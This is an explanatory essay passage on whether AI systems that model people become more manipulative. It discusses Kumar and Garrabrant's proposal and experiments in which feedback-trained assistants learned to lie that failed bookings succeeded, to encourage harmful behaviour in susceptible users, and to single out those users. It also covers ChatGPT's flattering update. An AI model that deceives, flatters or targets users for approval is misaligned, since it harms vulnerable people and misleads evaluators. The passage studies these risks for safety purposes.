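Even if a system has no model of people, engineers who keep rejecting and repairing it until its designs pass may end up selecting a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts only when people inspect a design, while an AI that models its inspectors can optimize against them throughout its work.

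Their second argument is that a mistake in the AI's software would do more harm if the AI understood people. A system that pursues the wrong goal could use a good psychological model to hide what it is doing or find loopholes its operators would overlook. In their words, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A sign error could even make a system pursue the opposite of what people want, which would be worse if the system knew exactly what they want. They also mention that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

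Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider these arguments decisive, and they describe the drawbacks of their proposal. An AI that proves theorems may not need to know about people, but it is unclear how theorems alone would lead to a good future. Most useful tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want. Even a transit system is for people to use, and puzzles contain information about the people who wrote them. AI systems that model people may also work better.

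Avoiding human models has become harder since 2019, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Self-driving cars have always needed human models. But a system can model some aspects of human behavior without modeling others. A factory robot that assumes people walk at up to 1.6 meters per second has a model of human behavior that helps it avoid collisions but is almost useless for deceiving an inspector. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is strongest against models of how people judge and what persuades them.

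### Learning whom to manipulate

In one set of experiments, AI systems learned to exploit people's reactions without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to mark the assistant down for admitting the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drug use and approved of answers that encouraged them to give in, so the assistant learned to give such answers.

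When only 2% of the simulated users in the second setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant still learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behave badly with them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

Better predictions of people can make an AI more dangerous. Suppose an assistant that seeks approval gains 1 point by encouraging a susceptible user's harmful plan and loses 1 point by doing so with anyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible and the assistant can't tell who they are, encouragement loses 0.96 points on average, so it encourages no one. Now suppose it detects a clue shown by 90% of susceptible users and 5% of the others. Only 27% of users with the clue are susceptible, so encouraging them still loses approval on average. If the assistant finds a more accurate clue, which only 1% of the others show, that figure rises to 65%. Encouraging users with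 this clue now gains approval on average, although about a third of them are not susceptible.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, with limited success. They first mixed examples of safe behavior into the training data, as much as 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. It also improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking.

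The "users" were language models too, mostly small ones, so the experiments can't show how often real people would reward such behavior. The user descriptions also often made it obvious who was gullible, though Williams and colleagues found that the assistant could still learn to target users without being told this directly. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

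A milder form of the problem has since appeared in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the chatbot too flattering. The company said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that had been limiting flattery.

Williams and colleagues' results support Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about manipulation, but they also show a limit of the proposed solution. The assistant was given no separate behavior model, but it still learned which users to target because its goal was approval and the conversations contained clues about them. Leaving out an explicit model of people does not remove either cause.

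### Which dangers fall with accuracy, and which may grow?

Better predictions of what people will do should reduce accidents caused by surprise, if they cover the rare actions that matter. A car that correctly predicts that a pedestrian will step out can stop, and an agent that expects customers to leave out information can ask for it. Better predictions of individuals would help most where people differ, such as when one driver in ten has not seen the car.

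The risk of manipulation may grow when an AI's goal rewards it for changing what people do or think. With an accurate model of drivers, a merging car can predict who will brake, and it could use that prediction to prevent a crash or to push in front of more people. The car's goal determines how it uses the prediction, however accurate the prediction is.

More realistic simulated users could make an agent safer or less safe, depending on where its reward comes from. If the simulation includes the small share of people who approve of harmful advice, an agent rewarded for approval could learn to exploit them. An agent rewarded for changing the right order would have much less reason to do so. But a reward that doesn't depend on approval can also be wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as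 failures.

The risk is greatest when the person whose behavior the machine predicts also judges its work. Pedestrians don't evaluate self-driving cars, so learning more about pedestrians gives a car little help in fooling its testers. A chatbot's user, however, is often also its judge. Williams and colleagues note that paid evaluators are usually harder to target as individuals, because the model has no information about who will rate its answer. Developers could preserve that advantage by withholding information about evaluators from the systems they evaluate, while still letting a car learn as much as it can about how people cross the road.
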